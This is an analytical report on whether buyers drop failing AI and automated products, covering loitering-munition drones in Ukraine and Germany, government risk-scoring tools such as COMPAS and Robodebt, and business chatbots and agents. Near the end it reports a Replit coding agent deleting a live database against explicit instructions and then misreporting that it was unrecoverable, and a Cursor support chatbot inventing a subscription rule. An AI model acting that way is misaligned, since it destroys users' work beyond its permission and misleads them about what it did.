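Anduril sent about 100 of its Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024, and dev.ua reported that Ukrainian forces had not used them since. The drones lost contact with their operators under Russian jamming and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

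Anduril says Altius hit a significant number of Russian targets. That may be true even if the drone failed too often to be worth a crew's time. Neither side has published the number of flights.

The security service stopped using the product but kept using the technology. In one month for which Petrov reports figures, its special operations centre earned more points than any other unit in the country, about 11% of the total. The service also had plenty of alternatives. Ukrainian companies made 96% of the million drones that reached the front in 2024, according to DroneXL.

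The security service's refusal did not stop Anduril from getting another order for Altius drones for Ukraine, because the user was not the one paying. In March 2025, Britain announced that it would buy £30 million worth for Ukraine's forces, Jennings reports in *Ukraine conflict*. These drones were for the Black Sea, where jamming may be less of a problem than at the front, and Anduril may have improved them by then.

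### Helsing's HX-2

The German defence startup Helsing makes the HX-2, a loitering munition. It flies to an area, searches for a target and crashes into it once a human operator approves. Germany pays for the HX-2s that Helsing sends to Ukraine.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders of Helsing's HX-2 drone. Its main source was a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, which Kyiv Post also describes. In front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, only 25% of the HX-2s launched. The drones also lacked the AI components for finding targets and for steering during the flight and final approach. About 40% of the delivered HF-1s, an earlier Helsing model, were still in storage. Germany did not plan to order more Helsing drones until Ukraine expressed interest.

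Helsing (2026) rejected the report the same day. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that the drone had hit its target in nearly every military test in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Helsing was also delivering several hundred a month to Ukraine. The German ministry said only that its leaders had not reviewed or approved the presentation, and Ukraine declined to comment.

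Many of these claims are compatible. A unit's request becomes an order only if someone agrees to pay for it. Helsing had announced 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine in February 2025, enough to last 15 months at 400 a month without a new contract. The claims do conflict on how often the drones took off, and only the test records could settle that.

Helsing's test results also don't rule out poor results at the front, because a test range has no Russian jammers and the organisers can wait for good weather. The Jerusalem Post cites a Politico report that Helsing's drones hit their targets in 5 of 14 attempts in the Donbas.

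Later reporting shows that some soldiers want Helsing's HX-2 drone even though it still has faults. For DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter joined a crew near Pokrovsk. The drone's motor failed to start at first, and clouds then forced the crew to abort the flight. On its next mission, the crew hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant said that the HF-1 had also done badly until Helsing responded to complaints, after which it hit more than half its targets in the area. He would keep using the HX-2, but his unit gets it free, so this doesn't show that he would choose it over other drones if he had to spend points on it.

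Demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT was reportedly growing by October 2026. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes an industry source who said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with it in a year. The source, who referred to "our end-users", was probably on the seller's side. Ukrainian analysts cited in 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) caution that such claims are hard to check. By comparison, Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American Hornets in the summer of 2026 alone.

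The source attributed the growing demand mainly to problems with competing drones rather than to repairs. Many of those drones depend on the satellite network Starlink, which was unavailable in some areas and limited how fast a terminal could move. The HX-2 uses its own radio link. If the source is right, Helsing gained customers because the alternatives got worse, and might have gained them even if its drone had not become more reliable.

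The HX-2 case therefore looks more like a pause and a series of fixes than the loss of a customer. Ukraine's front-line crews seem to have contributed to both by leaving HF-1s in storage, telling Helsing what was wrong, and giving Germany a reason to wait before ordering more. Deliveries of drones already on order continued. Five days before Bloomberg's report, Germany handed over an aid package that included 600 more HF-1s, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026).

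### Germany buys for its own brigade

A month after that report, Germany bought the HX-2 for itself, along with the Virtus, a similar drone from the Berlin startup Stark. Both are for a German brigade stationed in Lithuania. The buyers here were a ministry and a parliamentary committee, and the soldiers who will use the drones had not yet received any.

The Virtus had failed four times in trials reported in November 2025, according to accounts in Handelsblatt and the Financial Times summarised by the Jerusalem Post. At a British base in Kenya, it missed both of its targets, and one drone's battery ignited on impact. Days earlier it had failed twice in front of the German military, once when it veered off course, caught fire and fell into a wood. A drone that hits half the time would have only a 1 in 16 chance of failing four times in a row, so that version of the Virtus was probably unreliable.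 STARK (2026) says it later demonstrated the drone's accuracy and reliability in extensive joint tests with the German military.

| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus | Rheinmetall FV-014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trouble before the contract | Launch failures in Ukraine | Four failed attempts in Kenya and Germany | No working demonstrator |
| First contract | About €269 million for 4,300 drones | About €269 million for 2,200 drones | About €300 million for 2,500 drones |
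| Original ceiling | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Parliamentary approval | February 2026 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Live-warhead trials | Passed in November 2026 | Passed in August 2026 | Still to come |

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, suffered the clearest setback from a poor trial. The ministry passed it over at first because it could not produce a functioning demonstrator, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DroneXL (2026). This delayed the company by seven weeks.

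The contracts themselves have stricter terms. Parliament's budget committee cut the ceilings for Helsing and Stark to €1 billion each and required a new vote for anything above that. Defense News (2026) adds that the ministry must report on progress and that the government can cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for those tests.

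The failed trials probably did not lead to the lower ceilings. The committee set the same limit for both companies, even though it had worse results for Stark. The newspaper junge Welt attributes the limit to how quickly new defences make drones obsolete. Some politicians also objected to Stark because the American investor Peter Thiel owns a small share of it. The committee has since made such conditions its usual practice, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement*, so they look more like ordinary caution than a penalty.

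The right to cancel gives each manufacturer a strong reason to fix its product. In effect, Germany tolerates early failures but withholds most of the money until the drone works, so a company that fails qualification loses most of a contract worth up to €1 billion. The ministry can then turn to two other suppliers. Defensemirror.com's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) reports that the ministry chose three partly in case one never reached mass production.

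How much this achieves depends on how hard the tests are. The procurement office did not say how many shots it fired or how many hit (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The army also wants to start equipping the brigade in 2027, so officials would find it awkward to fail everyone.

Stark has since found another user for the Virtus, a Danish reconnaissance unit that finished training on it in December 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026). The crashes of 2025 evidently did not keep the weapon out of the export market.

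### What the points leave out

The Brave1 Market rewards soldiers for hitting the enemy. The published point values include no deduction for harming a civilian, and a unit has no reason to send in video of a drone that strayed into a village. Soldiers may care a great deal about avoiding such accidents, but they earn no extra points for using a drone that causes fewer of them.

Some kinds of safety improve even when crews choose drones for effectiveness. A drone that keeps its radio link and flies where the pilot steers it is more effective and less likely to hit the wrong building. Crews also have good reason to avoid a drone whose battery catches fire beside them. But a more effective drone isn't necessarily safer when its software has to identify targets. A crew near Pokrovsk told DW that the HX-2 can pick out targets by itself but can't tell whether one has already been destroyed. Hitting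 a destroyed target again wastes a drone, so the crew will complain. If the software mistook a civilian van for a military one, the crew might never find out.

Officials set the point values, so they could change the incentives. Columbia SIPA reports that military commanders and Brave1's leaders meet every week to adjust the values, and that they recently raised the reward for evacuating the wounded with ground robots. They have also raised the reward for killing or seriously wounding Russian soldiers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) credits that increase with measurable results. A deduction for civilian harm would be much harder to run, because units would have to report their own mistakes and lose equipment for doing so.

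The German debate has had a similar gap. Pflueger (2026), a critic of the purchases, complains that people argued about whether the drones work but hardly at all about whether Germany should have such weapons.

### Weaker units and the American copy

The main criticism of Ukraine's points system is that it favours units that are already strong. Columbia SIPA found that the top 50 of about 400 units account for around 70% of recorded strikes. A struggling unit may need better drones most and have the fewest points to buy them. The ministry says that equipment bought with points comes on top of central supplies, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Because strong units earn more points, the most skilled crews also place many of the orders. They are good judges of a drone, but they may get good results from one that an average crew can't handle.

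Columbia SIPA also criticises Brave1 as slow by front-line standards. Brave1 added ground robots to its catalogue only after they were in wide use, and it takes its priorities from a general staff that is some distance from the fighting. Many units use their own workshops to modify what they receive. That solves the immediate problem, but the manufacturer may never learn that its product needed fixing.

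The US Army opened its own version, the UAS Marketplace, in March 2026. Units can compare and order drones and rate them from one to five stars, and the manufacturer receives the ratings immediately. The Army did not copy the points system, but Columbia SIPA recommends adopting parts of it and creating a single marketplace for all approved off-the-shelf equipment. A Pentagon task force already has a separate marketplace for defences against drones. Columbia SIPA cautions that simply merging the two may not be feasible, because the task force's marketplace is also meant for police and private security companies.

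The American copy lacks much of what lets Ukrainian soldiers reject a bad product. It had about 30 systems soon after it opened, all from existing Army programmes, while the Brave1 Market has more than 3,000 products. Ukrainian soldiers order and write reviews on their own phones, which American secrecy rules would not allow. Most American crews will rate a drone after an exercise, where they may never face the kind of jamming that led Ukraine's security service to stop using Altius.

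## Do governments abandon risk-scoring tools after errors and bias are documented?

Public agencies use software to score people or places for the risk of something the agency wants to prevent, such as a new crime, benefit fraud or child neglect. A judge, caseworker or police officer then uses the score to decide whom to detain, investigate or watch. People who are wrongly flagged can't choose a different tool, whereas a Ukrainian crew that gets a bad drone can order another model. Some risk-scoring tools use machine learning and others apply a few fixed rules, but the decision whether to keep one is much the same for both.

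Agencies buy risk-scoring tools, but errors mostly harm the people being scored, who often don't know the tools exist. An agency can even gain from errors. If a fraud tool leads it to demand repayments that people don't owe, it keeps the money it collects until someone forces it to give the money back. We therefore expect agencies to react weakly to documented errors unless courts, the press or voters hold them to account.

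### What studies of cancelled systems can show

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61 cases, mostly during 2020. They studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people.

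Only 31 of the 61 systems were in full use when governments stopped them. Nine more ended after a trial and three during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive. These 18 may be responses to failures elsewhere, but they are not cases of a buyer dropping a product after it failed.

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision, an average of about 2.4 per system. The most common was an agency's own doubts about whether the system worked, in 31 cases. Protest or criticism from civil society contributed in 26 cases, critical reporting in 24, legal action in 19, and concern inside government about privacy or bias in 13. Agencies therefore seem to care about poor performance, but many of these cases also involved outside pressure. Of the 31 systems already in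 full use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms in government and business that critics wanted withdrawn, including cases where the campaign failed. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. In most of those 24 cases, the organisation in charge chose to stop using the algorithm. Cases that depended on courts or regulators enforcing existing law took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

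Neither study shows how often governments abandon a tool after it fails. Redden and colleagues searched only for cancelled systems, and nobody knows how many similar systems stayed in use, so the 61 they found could be 10% of the total in those countries or 1%. Johnson and colleagues' 60% is not a general rate either, because they chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and publicity makes abandonment more likely. They also counted a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it.

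In Johnson and colleagues' cases, consumer products ended faster than tools that agencies used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than tools built into an agency's routine work, which staff would have to replace with a new process the next day. Both patterns fit medical AI, where hospitals found Watson for Oncology easier to drop than Epic's built-in sepsis alert.

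### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime. It combines criminal records with answers to a questionnaire and gives scores from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant.

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters matched the scores to later criminal records and counted medium and high scores as flags. Among defendants who were not arrested for a new crime within two years, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

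The tool was also not very accurate for anyone. It ranked pairs of defendants correctly by risk about 64% of the time, close to the original Epic Sepsis Model's performance at Michigan. Only 20% of the people it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

Northpointe, now Equivant, rejected the finding of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the reporters ignored the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants, and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support part of this. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended, so a flag was about equally predictive for both groups.

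Both sides could be right because their measures of fairness conflict. A group's false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but get flagged anyway, depends on three other numbers:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the positive predictive value, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60% and an m of 35% for both groups, its false positive rate would still be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

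*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a more general version. A score is calibrated if, in each group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot also give reoffenders the same average score in both groups and do the same for non-reoffenders. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) adds that the conflict disappears only if the groups' rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly who will reoffend.

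ProPublica's data mistakenly included some people who had reoffended but had been followed for less than two years, while excluding similar people who had not reoffended. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting this error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the share of flags that were correct but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured gap in reoffending is partly a result of bias.

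The proof weakens buyers' case for switching tools. An agency concerned about the gap in false positives could buy a competitor's tool and find a similar gap, unless that tool predicted much better or was less equal across groups on another measure of accuracy. Relying on judges and officers alone also produces errors, which are harder to measure.

### What buyers of COMPAS did

Less than two months after ProPublica's story, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that judges could consider COMPAS scores but could not let them decide a sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing police and taking a car without its owner's consent, and the sentencing judge cited his high scores when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula the company kept secret, but the justices upheld his sentence. According to ProPublica's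 *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the ruling cited the investigation and required written warnings about the tool's limits.

Wisconsin's prison and probation department, the actual buyer of COMPAS, saw no reason to stop using it. In its *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, the department responded to the news reports by restating its commitment to risk-scoring tools. By 2020, prisoners needed a medium or high COMPAS score to enter some of the programmes that prepare them for release (Wisconsin Department of Corrections, 2020).

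Wisconsin still used COMPAS heavily nine years after the ruling. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) records 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025 and $1,156,321 spent on the software. That is about $40 per assessment, but the money also pays for the case-management system staff use to write plans, track drug tests and prepare reports for judges. As with Epic, a buyer that wanted to drop the score would have to separate it from software its staff use every day.

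Other agencies still use COMPAS. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, tested it for a New Mexico jail that uses it to decide how securely to house inmates. Staff there overrode its recommendation in only about 4.8% of cases. Severson says hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, but cites sources from 2009 and 2019, so the current number is uncertain. There seems to be no public count of agencies that have dropped it.

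Agencies may have had good reasons to keep using the tools. In *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than 10,000 court records from before and after Broward County introduced COMPAS. Judges became less likely to lock up both Black and white defendants, because so many defendants received low scores, but the gap between the two groups widened. Officials could see that as a success or a failure, depending on whether they cared more about having fewer people in jail or about equal treatment. Other changes in the courts over the same years could also have contributed to these results.

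Legislators and voters have sometimes been more willing than agencies to turn down risk scores. In 2020, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, though the bail industry had campaigned against it to protect its business. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10349* (2026), introduced in May, would bar the state's prison department from using AI to evaluate people for parole. The bill, which went to a committee, doesn't name COMPAS, so its effect on existing tools would depend on how officials read the definition of AI. A decade after ProPublica's story, the Council on Criminal Justice (2026) still lists risk assessment among the criminal justice uses of AI that pose the most serious risks to equity.

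### What ended the benefit-fraud tools

Benefit-fraud tools have had the worst documented failures. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. When the figures didn't match, it spread the annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the scheme would count them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and would demand money back.

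Newspapers reported on incorrect debts in December 2016, and the national ombudsman criticised the scheme the following April. The government changed its letters and website but kept the averaging. It did not stop raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019, days before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. It later agreed to refund A$721 million, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

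From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used its MiDAS system to accuse people of unemployment fraud without any human check. The state demanded penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. It later reviewed about 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93% were wrong. Redden and colleagues attribute the end of the automatic accusations to a federal lawsuit and pressure from the federal government.

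The Netherlands had two separate tools. SyRI combined government databases to find neighbourhoods and people at risk of fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to privacy, partly because the government would not explain how SyRI worked. The other tool scored applications for childcare benefits, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The court's ruling concerned SyRI and was about privacy rather than errors, although Johnson and colleagues attribute the false accusations to the algorithm the court stopped.

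The childcare score was also only part of the problem. Dutch officials demanded that families repay their entire allowance over small paperwork mistakes, so even an accurate score could have led to ruinous debts.

| Tool | Problem first publicly documented | End of use | Time taken | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Press reports, December 2016 | November 2019 | About 3 years | A court case that the government conceded |
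| Dutch childcare-benefit score | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | 2020 | About 3 years | The tax authority, under pressure from the press, parliament and the privacy regulator |
| SyRI | Lawsuit over privacy, March 2018 | February 2020 | About 2 years | A court ruling |
| MiDAS fraud decisions | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | August 2015 | About 4 months | The lawsuit and federal pressure |
| Oregon child-welfare tool | Press story about a similar tool, April 2022 | June 2022 | About 2 months | The agency, after the story and a senator's questions |

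The short time for MiDAS is misleading, because people had been contesting false accusations well before the lawsuit. None of the five tools ended because of an election. Australia's government won re-election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch tax authority had already stopped using the score when the government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021. The Dutch prime minister won the next election two months later.

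The savings that agencies would lose seem to explain much of the delay. The Australian government had expected Robodebt to save more than A$1 billion, so ending it meant giving up those savings as well as admitting a mistake. The legal challenge reversed this financial incentive because the government might have to repay each wrong debt.

Governments can move much faster when the people harmed are numerous and well organised. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams, England used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers proposed, lowering nearly 40% of them. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm four days after publishing the results. The change was also easy to make because the teachers' grades already existed. People flagged by Robodebt, by contrast, received their letters one at a time, and many assumed the debt was real.

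### Why child-welfare agencies left sooner

Oregon used a tool to score calls to its child-abuse hotline and help staff decide which families to investigate. In April 2022, the Associated Press reported that a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would have flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation if staff had followed it automatically. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then asked the state's officials about racial bias. Johnson and colleagues report that the officials decided to drop Oregon's tool two weeks after the story, although it had been in use for four years.

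Allegheny County kept its tool, even though the story was about that tool. Its officials disputed the analysis and pointed out that staff often overruled the score. The other buyer dropped its tool after the same evidence came out, which suggests that the senator's questions, or how much each agency relied on its tool, mattered more than the finding.

Other child-welfare agencies have abandoned tools before full use. Redden and colleagues studied four such projects in detail. Those in Denmark, New Zealand and the London borough of Hackney never got past development or a trial. The fourth, in Illinois, ran from 2015 to 2017 and reportedly alarmed staff by predicting that particular children would die. By contrast, all four fraud tools the researchers studied in detail had been in full use.

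One explanation is that errors do more harm to child-welfare agencies than to agencies that use fraud tools. When a tool rates a child as safe and the child then dies, the agency faces an inquiry and its director may lose their job. An agency using a fraud tool loses some money if the tool misses a fraudster, and may gain money if it accuses an innocent person. But four projects of each kind are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how controversial each proposal was before it began.

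### Gunshot detectors and predictive policing

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. Software classifies each bang, a SoundThinking employee listens to it, and police receive an alert with a location. Cities buy the system by subscription, so they must regularly decide whether to renew.

Chicago and New York, two of the largest customers of the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, made opposite decisions after reports with similar findings. In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general reported that police had found evidence of a gun crime after only 9.1% of about 50,000 alerts. The city kept paying for the system for another three years. Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract during his 2023 mayoral campaign, and as mayor he switched the system off in September 2024, although a majority of the city council wanted to keep it. In New York,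 the city comptroller reported in June 2024 that police had confirmed shootings after between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months he examined. That December, the police department renewed its contract for three years for about $22 million.

Chicago decommissioned ShotSpotter after false positives, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2026) describes, but the comparison with New York suggests that the election was the deciding factor. The errors probably contributed, since the inspector general's figures were campaigners' best argument. The death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom a Chicago officer shot after responding to an alert in March 2021, probably contributed too.

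The figures also don't measure how often ShotSpotter is wrong. Police may find nothing because nobody fired a gun, or because the shooter left and took the evidence. A police chief can therefore see a 9% confirmation rate and still believe most alerts were real. This makes ShotSpotter close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Total revenue at SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, rose by about 10% in 2024, to $102 million, although the company also sells other products and lost Chicago as a customer only late in the year.

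Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. The Los Angeles Police Department used two of these programs. One, LASER, listed "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. The department's inspector general found serious problems with the list, including that nearly 10% of the people on it had no recorded "quality interactions" with police, and the department suspended LASER in 2019. It dropped the other program, PredPol, in April 2020. Activists had campaigned against PredPol for years, but the police chief said that the pandemic had left too little money for it. He may have given that reason to avoid admitting that the critics were right, and the department might have dropped PredPol even if it had had more money.

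Some police departments stopped using PredPol before anyone had published evidence that it failed. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice puts its success rate in Plainfield, New Jersey, at under 1%. Journalists calculated that figure in 2023 from predictions made in 2018, after Plainfield had already dropped the software because officers hardly used it. Clinicians ignored sepsis alerts in a similar way, but in Plainfield the buyer also gave up on the product. PredPol was separate from the department's other software, so the city lost little by dropping it.

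The German state of Baden-Württemberg came closest to a proper buyer's trial. It began testing PRECOBS, a burglary-prediction program, in 2015, brought in outside researchers to evaluate it, and decided in 2019 not to adopt it. Redden and colleagues treat this as good practice, and it is one of the clearest cases of an agency's own evaluation informing its decision.

### Facial recognition after wrongful arrests

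Police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's image with databases of photographs. In January 2020, a wrong match led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. The case became public that June. In September, the city council voted six to three to extend the software contract, at a cost of about $220,000.

Detroit kept its facial recognition supplier, DataWorks Plus, but changed how its officers use the software. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, they can't arrest someone based on a match alone or put someone in a photo line-up without other evidence. The city also paid him $300,000, more than the contract extension had cost. Johnson and colleagues report a similar outcome in Arkansas, where the state had to pay $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, while the algorithm's developer paid nothing.

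Police in Wales also ended up with tighter rules. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly checked it for bias. The force rewrote its policies and started using the technology again in 2022.

Rules for police use of facial recognition may be a reasonable response to wrongful arrests, because many of those arrests happened when officers skipped ordinary steps such as checking alibis. But officers don't always follow the rules. By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial-recognition matches, and the Tennessee woman jailed over a North Dakota fraud case appears to be a later example.

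Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned official use of facial recognition by early 2022. The cities often cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had found that commercial systems misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The cities were responding to documented bias, but most banned the technology before their own police had a publicly known failure with it.

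Bans have not always lasted. New Orleans prohibited facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for violent crimes in 2022, after murders rose sharply. In 2025, the *Washington Post* revealed that the city's police had been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of facial-recognition cameras, apparently violating the remaining limits. The police chief had paused the alerts that April, before the story appeared.

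### Replacements for abandoned tools

Several agencies that dropped a tool soon adopted another. Oregon moved to Structured Decision Making, a standard set of questions that many child-welfare agencies use to decide which calls need an investigation. It is simpler than the old tool, and staff can see how it produces a result, but it still sorts families by risk. Los Angeles police replaced PredPol with a programme that also used data to direct patrols, and critics said it had many of the same flaws.

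PredPol's technology also outlasted the company, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking had acquired some of its intellectual property before it closed, and Johnson and colleagues note that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the prediction software. A city that dropped PredPol and later bought patrol software from SoundThinking would be buying a closely related product from a new supplier.

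Failures of the fraud tools led to more lasting restrictions. In 2017, Michigan passed a law requiring fraud decisions to be made by people. The state kept using MiDAS for the rest of its unemployment work, though, and later hired the consultancy Deloitte to build a successor. Australia still compares benefit claims with tax records, but no longer treats an average as proof of a debt. The Dutch parliament has since passed a law that lets public bodies and some private organisations pool data to look for crime and fraud. Opponents call it "Super SyRI", although it doesn't restore SyRI itself.

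Amsterdam abandoned a risk-scoring model after it performed poorly in a live trial. Aware of the childcare scandal, the city had spent years developing the model to select welfare applications for investigation, testing it for bias and adjusting it to treat groups more equally. In the 2023 trial, the model still wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project after spending several hundred thousand euros and left the selection to its caseworkers. It did not yet depend on the model, and caseworkers were still selecting applications themselves.

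## Do businesses pull back from AI models and agents after incidents?

A business can usually drop an AI model faster than a welfare agency can drop a risk score. Many companies pay developers for each token (a fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes, so they can cut spending as soon as they lose confidence in it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that usage fees from business customers made up about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of that revenue comes from customers who can leave with little or no notice.

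Business customers also switch suppliers readily. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that by December 2025 OpenAI's share of business spending on direct access to models had fallen from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 24% to 40% (Axios, *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead*, 2026). Customers therefore have acceptable alternatives and can switch to them cheaply, unlike the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model.

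### Chatbots, a drive-through and a deleted database

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada's rules did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Journalists then noticed that the chatbot was no longer on the airline's website.

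Air Canada may have removed its chatbot because of the error, but it had described the chatbot as an experiment and could already have been planning to end it. The payment was trivial, so if the ruling prompted the removal, the airline was probably more worried about similar claims or further publicity.

McDonald's ended a trial of one supplier's AI ordering system but later turned to another supplier. From 2021 it tested an IBM system that took spoken orders, eventually at more than 100 drive-throughs in the United States. Customers posted videos of the system putting bacon on ice cream and adding hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order. In 2022 an analyst estimated that the system got a little over 80% of orders right, against a target of 95%. In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it was ending the trial but still expected to use voice ordering. It later planned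 AI drive-throughs with Google.

This roughly fits the market argument, since McDonald's saw poor results in its IBM trial and turned to one of IBM's competitors. But McDonald's had signed a broad technology deal with Google in December 2023, six months before it ended the trial, so it may have been moving work to Google anyway.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a project run by Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, even though he had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly reported that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin kept using Replit. Less than two months later, the company raised $250 million and said that its annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve,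 had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in under a year.

In April 2025, the support chatbot for Cursor, a coding tool, invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device, and several users said publicly that they had cancelled in response. The company apologised and began labelling support emails written by AI. Its annualised revenue still passed $500 million by June, so the cancellations were small compared with the number of new customers.

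In May 2025, the chief executive of the payments company Klarna said that using AI to cut customer service costs had lowered quality. The company began hiring human agents again but kept its AI assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 employees by November. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of a A$440,000 fee for a report that contained false AI-generated references. The same week, it announced that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 staff. Deloitte had probably negotiated that deal long before the refund, but it did not postpone the announcement.

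These failures seem to have cost the deploying companies little money. Financial loss was the main harm to the company in only two of the 68 chatbot failures that Le Jeune and colleagues collected. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI testing, also ran ten moderation systems on the recorded conversations and found that the systems left a significant gap in protection. A company that adds a filter after an embarrassing reply may therefore still be exposed to further failures.

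### What surveys of cancelled projects measure

Surveys disagree about how often AI harms the companies that use it. A survey reported by Stanford HAI found that 8% of organisations had experienced an AI incident in 2025. McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) found that 51% of organisations using AI had seen at least one negative consequence, and that inaccuracy had caused problems for nearly a third of respondents. The accounting firm EY, which sells advice on AI risk, surveyed 975 executives at large companies in 2025. It found that 99% of the companies had lost money to AI-related risks, and 64% had lost more than $1 million.

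Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each survey defines harm. EY included regulatory breaches and setbacks to sustainability goals, while people asked about "incidents" may have thought only of serious events. By EY's definition, almost every large company has suffered a loss, so such losses don't make most companies give up AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026 and that the share has risen steadily since late 2022.

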